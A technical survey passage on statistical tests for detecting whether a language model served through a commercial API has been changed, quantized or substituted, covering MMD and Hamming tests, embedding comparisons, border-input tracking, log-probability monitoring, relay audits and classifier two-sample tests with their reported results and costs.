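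Light fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B at a very low learning rate on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. It did so with Wikipedia prompts even when the training data was code, so a test on the raw text appears to depend less on matching the topic of the training data than Kaplan's questions did.

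The comparison of Llama-3 8B with its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, is the closest in the study to a normal product release. When comparing characters, the test distinguished the two models 76% or 83% of the time, depending on which was the reference. It distinguished models from different families every time. It also detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 in at least 97% of trials, so an auditor can't treat a positive result as evidence of new weights.

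The choice of prompts also strongly affected power. In one comparison, the power to detect 8-bit quantization was 11% with English passages alone, 24% with Russian, 27% with German, and 100% with French or Spanish. Using more prompts, with 10 responses to each, steadily increased power. Collecting extra responses from the reference alone increased it only slightly.

The design was still in use in 2026, when *Beyond QA Matching* applied it, with 25 prompts and 10 responses to each, as a baseline for identifying which model another was derived from.

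### The audit of 31 endpoints in 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, which served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared responses character by character and flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. To reduce the influence of one unlucky sample, they repeated each test on ten samples at a 1% significance level and required at least half of the repeats to reject the hypothesis that the distributions were the same. They also tested the smaller models on coding problems and general chat prompts, with a stricter threshold to allow for the three tests.

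They flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Amazon, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. On the most expensive endpoint, a test cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts. On the cheapest endpoint, all three tests together cost less than two cents.

A flagged endpoint could be much less accurate than the reference or about as accurate. Perplexity's two smaller Llama models solved 0% and 6% of the coding problems, while the reference versions solved 17% and 67%. Perplexity's responses also seemed less varied. Three of its continuations of one bibliographic entry gave the same publisher and year, while the reference model's continuations did not all match. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Fireworks' flagged endpoint, however, solved 68% of the coding problems, one point more than the reference. Across pairs of endpoints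 and local versions, the distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the size of accuracy differences, but it did not indicate which of the two was better.

A pass was weak evidence that nothing had changed. Under the strict rule for the audit, the test would never have flagged an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B and would have flagged one of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Together AI, which had disclosed that it used quantization, passed on all four of its endpoints. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that the company learned of the results only on publication.)

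The auditors also had to rule out false alarms that had nothing to do with the weights. The default formatting for Llama-3.1 prompts inserts the current date. Gao and colleagues inferred from the prompt token counts the companies' endpoints reported that the endpoints did not do this at the time. If the auditors had used the default, the two sides would have received different prompts. Even with matched formatting, full-precision Llama-3.1 8B differed significantly from itself in 10% of tests on the coding problems, when a 1% significance level should have produced about 1%. The requirement that the test reject on half of the ten samples would have kept most of these false positives from being flagged.

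The audit used published weights as its reference. For a closed model, the auditor instead needs a batch of responses collected earlier from the same endpoint. The test can then show only that the endpoint has changed since that date, not whether the earlier version was the one the company had advertised.

### Why a repeat of the test found so little

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the Hamming test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and got much weaker results. They also used 25 multilingual Wikipedia prompts, 50-token responses, a temperature of 1 and a 5% significance level, with 1,000 shuffles per test. Against 8-bit versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near the 5% false alarm rate. Power was higher for 70-billion-parameter models, but a provider could lower it by sending only some requests to the modified version.

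The results appear to conflict mostly because the headline figures cover different cases. Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4% includes large models, watermarks and 4-bit quantization. Their results for 8-bit quantization of small models are also often poor: 8% for Llama-3.1 8B, 30% for Mistral 7B, 6% for Gemma-2 9B, 24% for Phi-3 Mini and 36% for OLMo 7B. Only their 79% for Llama-3 8B is far above what Cai and colleagues found.

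The choice of prompts could account for that result. The 79% is an average over ten sets of passages with a standard error of 8 points, which implies that results for single sets typically differed from the average by about 25 points. A repeat with one unfavorable set could come out much lower. The number of responses per prompt could matter just as much, because power rose so much between 10 and 50, but Cai and colleagues don't give the number in their description of the experiment. Comparing characters instead of tokens would also have lowered the power, although they define their kernel on tokens. Their use of shuffling is a less likely cause, because Gao and colleagues found that it made little difference.

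Another repeat, by Zhu and colleagues, supports the pessimistic figures for small models. They ran the Hamming test on characters with 10 real user prompts, 10 responses to each, 30 tokens per response and a temperature of 0.5. They varied the share of requests that went to the quantized model from 0% to 100% and averaged the power over that range. The average was between 4% and 16% for 8-bit versions of three small models, and between 21% and 63% for 4-bit versions. These averages understate the power against a complete replacement, but the 8-bit averages are so low that this power was probably low too. Zhu and colleagues' own test did better in most of the 4-bit comparisons. However, *DiFR* (2025) points out that it needs the logits of a reference model, whereas the MMD test needs only samples and so also works on closed models.

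The test's power on one model is therefore a poor guide to its power on another. An auditor can measure the power for her own prompts by making a known change, such as adding a line to the system prompt, and checking how often the test detects it. She can't quantize a closed model herself, so she can't measure how well the test detects quantization this way.

Cai and colleagues also object that different serving software can produce large distances between honest copies of the same model. They cite Together as an example, although its endpoints all passed the 2024 audit. Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence. When they moved three models from one type of Nvidia chip to another, the Hamming test detected a difference in 8% to 14% of trials, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Whether these count as false alarms depends on whether the auditor considers the hardware part of what she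 is testing.

### Comparing meanings instead of characters

A string kernel treats "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as almost entirely different. The example comes from Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, who compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

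s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

The auditor samples responses to one prompt from each version. She computes the similarity of every pair of old responses and of every old response with every new one. If the versions respond to the prompt in the same way, both sets should have the same distribution. Rauba and colleagues measure the gap between the distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical, and use a permutation test to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. They shuffle the responses and recalculate the similarities each time, because similarities that involve the same response are not independent.

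A missing space or a reordered sentence should hardly change an embedding, so a difference detected by this test is more likely to reflect a change in meaning. Embedding the responses adds little cost. In January 2025, OpenAI charged between 2 and 13 cents per million tokens. However, the test loses sensitivity to anything the embedding model ignores. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret a negative result as no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, without claiming that the distributions are the same.

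The verdict can depend on the embedding model and on the distance. Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a health question and tested whether the responses changed. None of four medical roles made a significant difference with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, two of eight roles changed the responses significantly, compared with all eight under the energy distance, a close relative of MMD. Rauba and colleagues describe the verdicts as comparatively consistent across distances, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The permutation test controls the false alarm rate for each combination of embedding model and distance, but an auditor who tried several combinations and reported the most striking one would lose that protection.

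The test also seems to have had little power as Rauba and colleagues ran it. They compared GPT-4's responses to a fixed prompt with those of eight other models and found a significant difference for only two, Llama-3.1 8B and the tiny SmolLM-135M. They list GPT-2 among the eight, so the test failed to distinguish GPT-4 from a far weaker model released in 2019. The Hamming test distinguished every pair of model families, but it used 25 prompts and 250 responses per model, so the comparison doesn't show that embeddings are worse. In another experiment, they altered details of a patient's health that should have changed the medical advice. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected at most 23% of these changes for any model. The experiment can't show whether the test missed changes in the advice or the models ignored the new details.

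The method never compares new responses with each other, so it would miss some changes even with unlimited samples. Suppose the old version recommends surgery half the time and medication otherwise, while the new version always recommends surgery. Two old responses agree half the time, and so do an old response and a new one. Because the two sets of similarities have the same distribution, the test will usually miss the change, even though patients who would have been told to take medication are now told to have surgery.

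MMD includes the missing comparison. If agreement scores 1 and disagreement 0, the squared distance in this example is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, a very large value. An auditor can get the same benefit with embeddings by using a kernel such as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies MMD with this kernel to the prompts that users send, in order to spot attempts to copy a model, and averages over several values of σ so that the result depends less on any one of them. The calculation is the same for responses.

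## Can a few sensitive prompts detect a change more cheaply?

A test on whole responses needs hundreds of samples because a small change to a model barely shifts most of its token probabilities. But the shift is large for a few prompts. An auditor who finds these prompts can sample from those alone and needs only one token from each response.

### Why a near-tie is so sensitive

Suppose that a response can begin with only two tokens, A and B, and that A's logit exceeds B's by d. At temperature T, the model starts with A with probability

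p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Suppose an update moves d from 0 to 0.05. At T = 1, p rises from 50% to 51.2%, and an auditor would need about 25,000 responses from each version to detect the change with 80% power. At T = 0.01, p rises from 50% to 99.3%, and about ten responses from each version would be enough.

In general, a shift in d changes p at the rate p(1 − p)/T, while a single draw has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one draw reveals about a small shift in d:

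I = p(1 − p) / T²

The number of draws needed to detect a given small shift is inversely proportional to I. Lowering the temperature increases I without limit if the tokens are exactly tied, but eventually destroys it if they are not:

| Gap d between the logits | I at T = 1 | I at T = 0.1 | I at T = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0045 | practically 0 |

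Chauvin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for a full vocabulary and for changes to the model's weights. If the weights move slightly in a direction h, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one draw is

SNR²(h) = hᵀ J_zᵀ Σ(p) J_z h / T²

where J_z records how each logit responds to each weight, and Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of a single draw. With two tokens, this reduces to I times the square of the rate at which the gap changes. As T approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if one token has the highest logit and grows without limit if two or more share it. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition. The only exceptions at a tie are weight changes that move all the tied logits equally, and almost no direction does that. They call a prompt with such a tie a border input. The result holds whatever the weights are, so an outsider can use it without seeing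 them.

Ties occur because computers round numbers. With exact arithmetic, they would almost never happen. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two slightly different logits can round to the same value. Logits also fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so near-ties can behave like ties.

The theory does not fully describe how endpoints behave at a temperature of exactly zero. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit as the temperature fell, but differed from that limit at zero. The serving software may handle zero differently, which could cause the jump, but Chauvin considers it unexplained.

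### Finding the prompts and testing them

The method that Chauvin and colleagues built on this result, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), has four steps:

1. Collect very short prompts, usually a single token each, to keep requests cheap.
2. Send each prompt three times at the lowest temperature available, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
3. Draw 50 outputs for each of five border inputs, as a record of the old version.
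4. Later, draw three outputs for each of the five and compare them with the record.

When a prompt's output is split evenly between two tokens, both appear within three draws 75% of the time. Using two draws per candidate would take almost the same number of draws per border input found, and using four would take fewer only if more than 75% of the candidates were border inputs. Border inputs are much rarer than that. Among 20,000 prompts for each of nine small models, Chauvin and colleagues found between 105 and 1,182 per model.

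The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies in the two samples. Suppose the old version's outputs split evenly between two tokens. The distance is 0.17 if the three new outputs split two to one between those tokens, and 0.5 if all three are the same one. Chauvin and colleagues average the distance over the five prompts.

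Three draws can suffice because an update that breaks a tie usually leaves one token winning every time. An unchanged prompt also gives three identical outputs with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so a single prompt would be poor evidence. But all five unchanged prompts do so with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. An auditor could allow for ties that survive an update by requiring fewer one-sided prompts, at the cost of more false alarms:

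| Prompts that must give three identical outputs | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| All 5 | 0.1% |
| At least 4 | 1.6% |
| At least 3 | 10% |
| At least 1 | 76% |

The last row is close to the decision rule in Chauvin and colleagues' pseudocode, which reports a change if any prompt has a token in one sample that is missing from the other. With 50 old draws and three new ones, that rule would usually report a change even if the model had not changed. The experiments use the average distance instead, so their results do not apply to the rule as written.

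These rates apply when draws are independent and the tied tokens are equally likely. If the old version chose one token 90% of the time on each prompt, all five prompts would each give three identical outputs about 21% of the time, even if the model had not changed. The auditor can use the 50 recorded outputs to find and replace such lopsided prompts.

### How small a change B3IT detects

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called TinyChange. It consists of copies of open models, altered to varying degrees by fine-tuning them on between 1 and 512 examples, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise to the weights. The fine-tuning examples are real conversations with GPT-4, because training on ordinary chat should be hard to notice. The original benchmark had 58 variants of each of five models. For B3IT, the researchers used nine models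 with up to 9 billion parameters and extended the range of changes in both directions, up to 4,096 training steps and down to much smaller amounts of deletion and noise.

They score each method by its AUC. This is the probability that a comparison between the original model and an altered copy scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself, so 0.5 is chance. B3IT reached 0.9 for $2.20 a year, assuming hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. Each test takes 15 requests, or about 131,000 a year. The next-best black-box method at that price, Gao and colleagues' Hamming test run at temperature zero, reached 0.61. The Hamming test needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the altered copy differed by a single step of fine-tuning.

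In the 2025 experiments, the Hamming test had an AUC of only 0.67 at its usual temperature of 1, despite costing $146 a year. The variants differed, but low temperature by itself seems to account for part of B3IT's advantage. Taking ten draws from each of five prompts also worked better than taking 50 from one prompt.

If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an alarm with an AUC of 0.9 would catch only about 57% of changes at a 5% false alarm rate. The 0.9 is also an average over changes of very different sizes. TinyChange contains only changes to the weights of small models, so results on it don't show how B3IT would respond to a new system prompt.

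### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. For some models that reason before answering, the researchers had to use the first word of the reasoning. Two Amazon endpoints hid the reasoning, so they could not use the method there.

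The 131 endpoints were all cheap, with an average price of at most 50 cents per million tokens. An earlier set of 93 included some better-known models. The researchers found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's endpoint but none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000 requests. They also found none for Gemini 3 Flash on either of two Google endpoints.

Once a day for 23 days, they monitored the 53 endpoints from this earlier set that had at least one border input. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lasting shift, so most of the eight probably changed in some way.

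Only one of the eight changes matches a provider's own announcement. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and noted this in its changelog. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had announced a redirect of that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made a similar swap. They don't link the remaining five changes to any announcement, and nobody has confirmed what happened.

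The searches cost less than half a cent per endpoint. At the average price of these endpoints, hourly monitoring would cost 52 cents a year.

### What token probabilities add

Border inputs are a way around the randomness of sampling, but an auditor with grey-box access can avoid it altogether, because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals their logit gap d. Each request measures d directly, with only small hardware and software fluctuations as noise, so the auditor doesn't need a prompt on which the two tokens are tied.

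This is the idea behind log-probability tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor 189 endpoints in 2025. The auditor repeatedly sends one short prompt, the letter "x", and requests one token of output with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. For each candidate i, she averages the log-probability over the old requests (āᵢ) and over the new ones (b̄ᵢ). The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all n candidates:

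S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If a candidate is missing from one of the returned lists, she fills in the lowest value on that list. She then uses a permutation test to check whether S is larger than chance would explain.

On the original TinyChange, Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with the Hamming test and with accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions:

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
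| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Hamming test | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking and the algebra questions have overlapping confidence intervals, so the clear advantage of log-probability tracking is that it is cheaper. It was also more sensitive to deleted weights. Its AUC was still at least 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was missing, whereas the algebra questions reached that level only when one in 16 was missing, and the Hamming test only when one in two was. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, since prompts of up to 33 tokens improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x".

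All three methods had trouble detecting changes made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the model. After one training step on the smallest Qwen model, LoRA had moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. An AUC for "one step of fine-tuning" therefore depends heavily on the kind of fine-tuning.

Few endpoints return log-probabilities, and newer models may not offer them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though GPT-5.1 still returned them. Providers can also block one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API.

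### Fixed prompts and the relay audit

An auditor can also skip the search for border inputs and ask every model the same simple questions. When asked for a random number or color, models tend to differ in which answers they give most often. Brückner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used these differences to tell 165 models apart, with prompts in four languages and one token per response. With about 120 requests, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed differences are equally common) was 10.6%.

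Miao, Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a formal test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026). A relay is a company that resells access to other companies' models, and it can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. The auditor asks five questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, at a temperature of 1. She collects 1,000 responses per question from a trusted endpoint and 50 from the relay.

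For each question, she counts how often each answer r came from each endpoint e. She then computes the counts μ that she would expect if both endpoints had the same answer frequencies, and compares them with the real counts n using Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ_e Σ_r (n_e(r) − μ_e(r))² / μ_e(r)

This gives a p-value for each question. The Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values p₁ to p₅ into one:

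C = (1/5) Σ_j tan(π(1/2 − p_j)), combined p-value = 1/2 − arctan(C)/π

The tangent gives very small p-values heavy weight. If one question has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005, so four uninformative questions do not hide one that reveals the substitution. The approximation also holds when the questions are somewhat dependent, as they could be if their requests went to the same server.

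The published algorithm assigns a question a p-value of 1 when every sample from both endpoints gives the same answer. That p-value adds minus infinity to the sum, so unless the software limits such values, one such question would prevent an alarm however much the other four differed.

Miao and colleagues ran 1,000 audits on each pairing of 16 models, including successive releases such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Even for the hardest substitution, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, the average combined p-value was about 0.005. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test made the right decision in more than 99.5% of audits. But this figure averages 15 substitutions with one case with no substitution, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 8%. An audit of one of these four models cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, plus 6 to 96 cents for the reference responses, which the auditor can reuse.

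The test also often raises an alarm when the instructions change but the model does not. When Miao and colleagues added a style or format instruction, such as a request for lowercase answers, the test raised an alarm in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, triggering an alarm in at most 31% of audits under minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. These alarms are false positives for an auditor trying to show that a relay substituted another model, but correct for one checking whether the version has changed.

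### Limits of sensitive prompts

Border inputs are sensitive because their ties break easily, so the auditor may have to find new inputs after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same prompts for every endpoint, but it needs 800 short requests per test, compared with B3IT's 15. In the paper's validation, the method detected a switch to 8-bit weights and an upgrade from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at the first test after each change. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 tests to detect. B3IT is still much cheaper when it works, because a new search for border inputs costs so little.

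The auditor also can't reuse one model's border inputs on another model. Chauvin and colleagues found that if a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being a border input on another provider's endpoint for the same model were 2.4 times those of other prompts. On a different model, its odds were almost the same as any other prompt's.

A more serious obstacle is that some models ignore the temperature setting, including Claude Sonnet 5, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. If such a model samples at a temperature of 1, a tied prompt yields no more per draw than the 0.25 in the first table, and border inputs lose their advantage. On endpoints that allow a temperature of zero, software that made the calculations fully repeatable would remove the variation that B3IT needs. The auditor would then have to use a slightly higher temperature, at which Chauvin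 and colleagues found more border inputs but of lower quality.

The test also misses changes that don't affect the first token. For instance, a provider could shorten responses by raising the probability of the token that ends them. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, since most updates alter weights that affect every token. A provider could also evade the test by recognizing the unusual one-token prompts and continuing to send them to the old version.

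An alarm does not show which behavior changed, or whether the change is large enough to matter. At best, the auditor can identify a replacement model she already knows. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, five responses per question were enough to pick the right substitute out of 15 candidates 98% of the time. A list of known candidates does not help with an unannounced update to a closed model. The cause may also lie outside the model. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

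## Can a trained classifier tell two versions apart?

A classifier two-sample test learns from the data what to look for, whereas MMD requires the auditor to decide in advance what makes two responses similar. The auditor trains a classifier to guess which version wrote each response, then checks its guesses on responses to new prompts. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, so an accuracy clearly above 50% is evidence of a change.

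### The test and its ceiling

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the method for data of any kind. Adapted to model versions, it has five steps:

1. Collect equally many responses from each version and label them "old" or "new".
2. Divide the prompts at random into a training part and a test part, and let each response follow its prompt.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
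4. Let it label the test responses, and compute the share it gets right.
5. Compare this accuracy with 50%.

If the model has not changed, the classifier's accuracy on n test responses has a standard error of √(1/(4n)), which is 5 percentage points for 100 responses and 1.1 points for 2,000.

Even a perfect classifier has a limit, which depends on how much the versions overlap. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the old and new versions give response y. The best possible classifier always picks the version more likely to have written y. With equal classes, its accuracy is

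A = ½ Σ_y max(P(y), Q(y))

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. Since P and Q each add up to 1,

A = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

TV is the total variation distance, which B3IT also uses. If the old version answers "yes" 80% of the time and the new one 60%, TV is 0.2 and no classifier can exceed 60% accuracy, however much data it trains on.

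With several prompts, TV is the average over the prompts if the classifier gets each prompt along with the response. Without the prompts, the ceiling can be lower. For example, if the new version outputs "yes" more often for half the prompts and less often for the other half, the pooled responses may look the same as before.

This test is poorly suited to rare behaviors because, by the same formula, a change that affects 1% of responses cannot raise the accuracy above 50.5%.

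### Why the prompts must be split

Suppose the old version answered one set of prompts in March and the new version answered a different set in April, with ten responses to each prompt. If the auditor splits the responses into training and test data at random, the classifier can learn that texts about sourdough, a topic found only in the March prompts, come from the old version. It will then label the sourdough responses in the test data correctly and score far above 50%, even if the model hasn't changed. Splitting by prompt, so that all ten responses to a prompt stay together, prevents this because the classifier has no training responses to the test prompts.

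Using the same prompts for both versions also removes the shortcut, but how the data is split into training and test sets still matters. If the endpoint caches responses, copies of the same text may land in both sets, and the classifier can memorize them.

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, measured how the split between training and test data affects a classifier's score. Several models analyzed 55 political statements five times each, and the classifier had to name the model that wrote each analysis. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.996 when analyses of the same statement could appear in both sets, 0.991 when each statement was confined to one set, and 0.978 on 24 new statements. Sharing statements between the sets raised the score only slightly, probably because all the models analyzed the same statements and wrote very differently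 from one another. In a comparison of two similar versions, where the true accuracy might be 52%, even a one-point increase from shared statements would matter.

### How well classifiers separate related models

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 responses from each chat model and tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. It identified the correct chat model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

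To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the responses and trained it again:

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters only, in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

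A classifier can identify these models well from word choice alone. It can still tell them apart after paraphrasing or translation replaces most of the words, so the models must also differ in what they write about or how they organize it.

Related models are harder to separate. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, with chance at 25%. For the closest pair, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 63.1%, with chance at 50%. Sun and colleagues also tried to tell apart responses from one copy of Llama 3.1 8B under different sampling methods, and accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%. With five temperatures from 0 to 1, accuracy was 37.9%, with chance at 20%.

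The paper calls the temperature result only marginally better than chance, which is fair if the goal is to identify the source of a single response. But an auditor wants to know whether two batches differ, and 59.6% accuracy on 2,000 test responses would be overwhelming evidence that they do, because it is more than eight standard errors above 50%.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) has the comparison closest to an ordinary update, between Llama 3.1 70B and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. It used 799 prompts and kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. The best ordinary classifier reached 66.4% accuracy, so by the ceiling formula the total variation distance between the two models is about a third or more. Classifiers that used just one kind of feature (length and layout, grammar, word choice or embeddings) each reached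 about 60%, so the best one was combining several weak signals.

Modarres and colleagues raised the accuracy to 73.3% by subtracting the average embedding of all the models' responses to a prompt from the embedding of each response. This removes the topic and leaves the differences between models. They treat the method as a diagnostic because someone with a single text of unknown origin could not use it, but an auditor who has sent the same prompts to both versions can.

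Another experiment added a LoRA fine-tune to a model at increasing strengths, from 5% to 100%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's accuracy at telling neighboring strengths apart stayed close to chance, while the difference from the original model grew steadily. A provider that updates a model in small steps could therefore pass every comparison with the previous version. An auditor can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a sample saved from an old one.

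Some releases differ from their predecessors far more than others. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions rewrite scientific abstracts and trained detectors to separate the rewrites from human writing. Detectors trained on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of the nearest earlier release. The classifier in *ReasonOps* (2026), which uses the reasoning that models write before answering, mislabeled Kimi-K2.5 as its predecessor Kimi-K2 in only 10% of cases.

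A classifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of prompt. When Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on eight model families, it was right 95% of the time on requests for arguments or advice but only 36% on requests to rewrite a text, which leave a model little freedom. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) reports similar results from applying Sun and colleagues' method to rewritten abstracts. Accuracy was about 80% to 90% for pairs of models from different companies, and about 60% for four models at once. Open-ended prompts are therefore a better choice for an auditor looking for any change at all.

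### Quantized models and results near 50%

Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to look for quantization. They compared four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to two 8-bit versions of each, using 10,000 training and 1,000 test responses per version. Across four types of classifier, the 32 accuracies ranged from 48.70% to 51.65%.

The top accuracy, 51.65%, is not evidence of a difference between the versions. With 2,000 test responses, it is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. If 32 independent classifiers guessed at random, the best would typically reach about 52.3%.

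But the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the power of the test. Solved for the number of test responses, with a 5% one-sided false alarm rate and 80% power, it becomes

n = [(0.82 + 0.84 √(¼ − ε²)) / ε]²

where ε is the amount by which the true accuracy exceeds ½.

| True accuracy of the classifier | Test responses needed |
| --- | --- |
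| 51% | about 15,450 |
| 52% | about 3,860 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |

With 2,000 test responses, a single test would detect a true accuracy of 51% only 23% of the time. But the 32 results average 50.15%, so these classifiers' typical true accuracy was probably below 51%.

Cai and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are ineffective at detecting quantization, and the data support that conclusion for classifiers trained this way. Quantization may still change the responses, though. In the same study, the Hamming test had some success with 8-bit versions of 70-billion-parameter Llama models, although it used far fewer responses. The two experiments had different prompts and temperatures, which could explain part of the difference in results. Another likely reason is that the classifiers were given only the responses, whereas the Hamming test compares responses to the same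 prompt.

### Getting more out of the same responses

Testing only whether a classifier's accuracy exceeds 50% can waste most of the evidence. Suppose the new version adds a certain disclaimer to 2% of its responses and the old version never does. The best possible accuracy is 51%, so the standard test needs about 15,450 test responses. Now suppose the classifier has learned to label a response "new" only when it contains the disclaimer. With 340 test responses from each version, the auditor would get at least five "new" labels about 80% of the time, all on responses from the new version. If the versions were the same, five such labels would all fall on the new version's responses only once in 32 times. The auditor should therefore count the classifier's labels separately for each version.

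Accuracy also doesn't reflect the classifier's confidence, because a guess made with 51% probability counts as much as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. Its test approximates a likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test possible when both distributions are known.

Kernel tests can also use a trained classifier. Let f(y) be +1 if the classifier labels a response "new" and −1 if it labels it "old", and let the kernel be k(y, y′) = f(y)f(y′). The squared MMD is then 16(A − ½)², where A is the classifier's accuracy, so the accuracy test is a kernel test with a very coarse kernel. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a neural network to produce the kernel that gives the test the highest power, and finds that this generally works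 better. *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) describes a simpler option, which is to compute the MMD on the internal features of a trained classifier. Liu and colleagues' benchmarks did not include versions of a language model, so the size of the gain for an audit is unknown.

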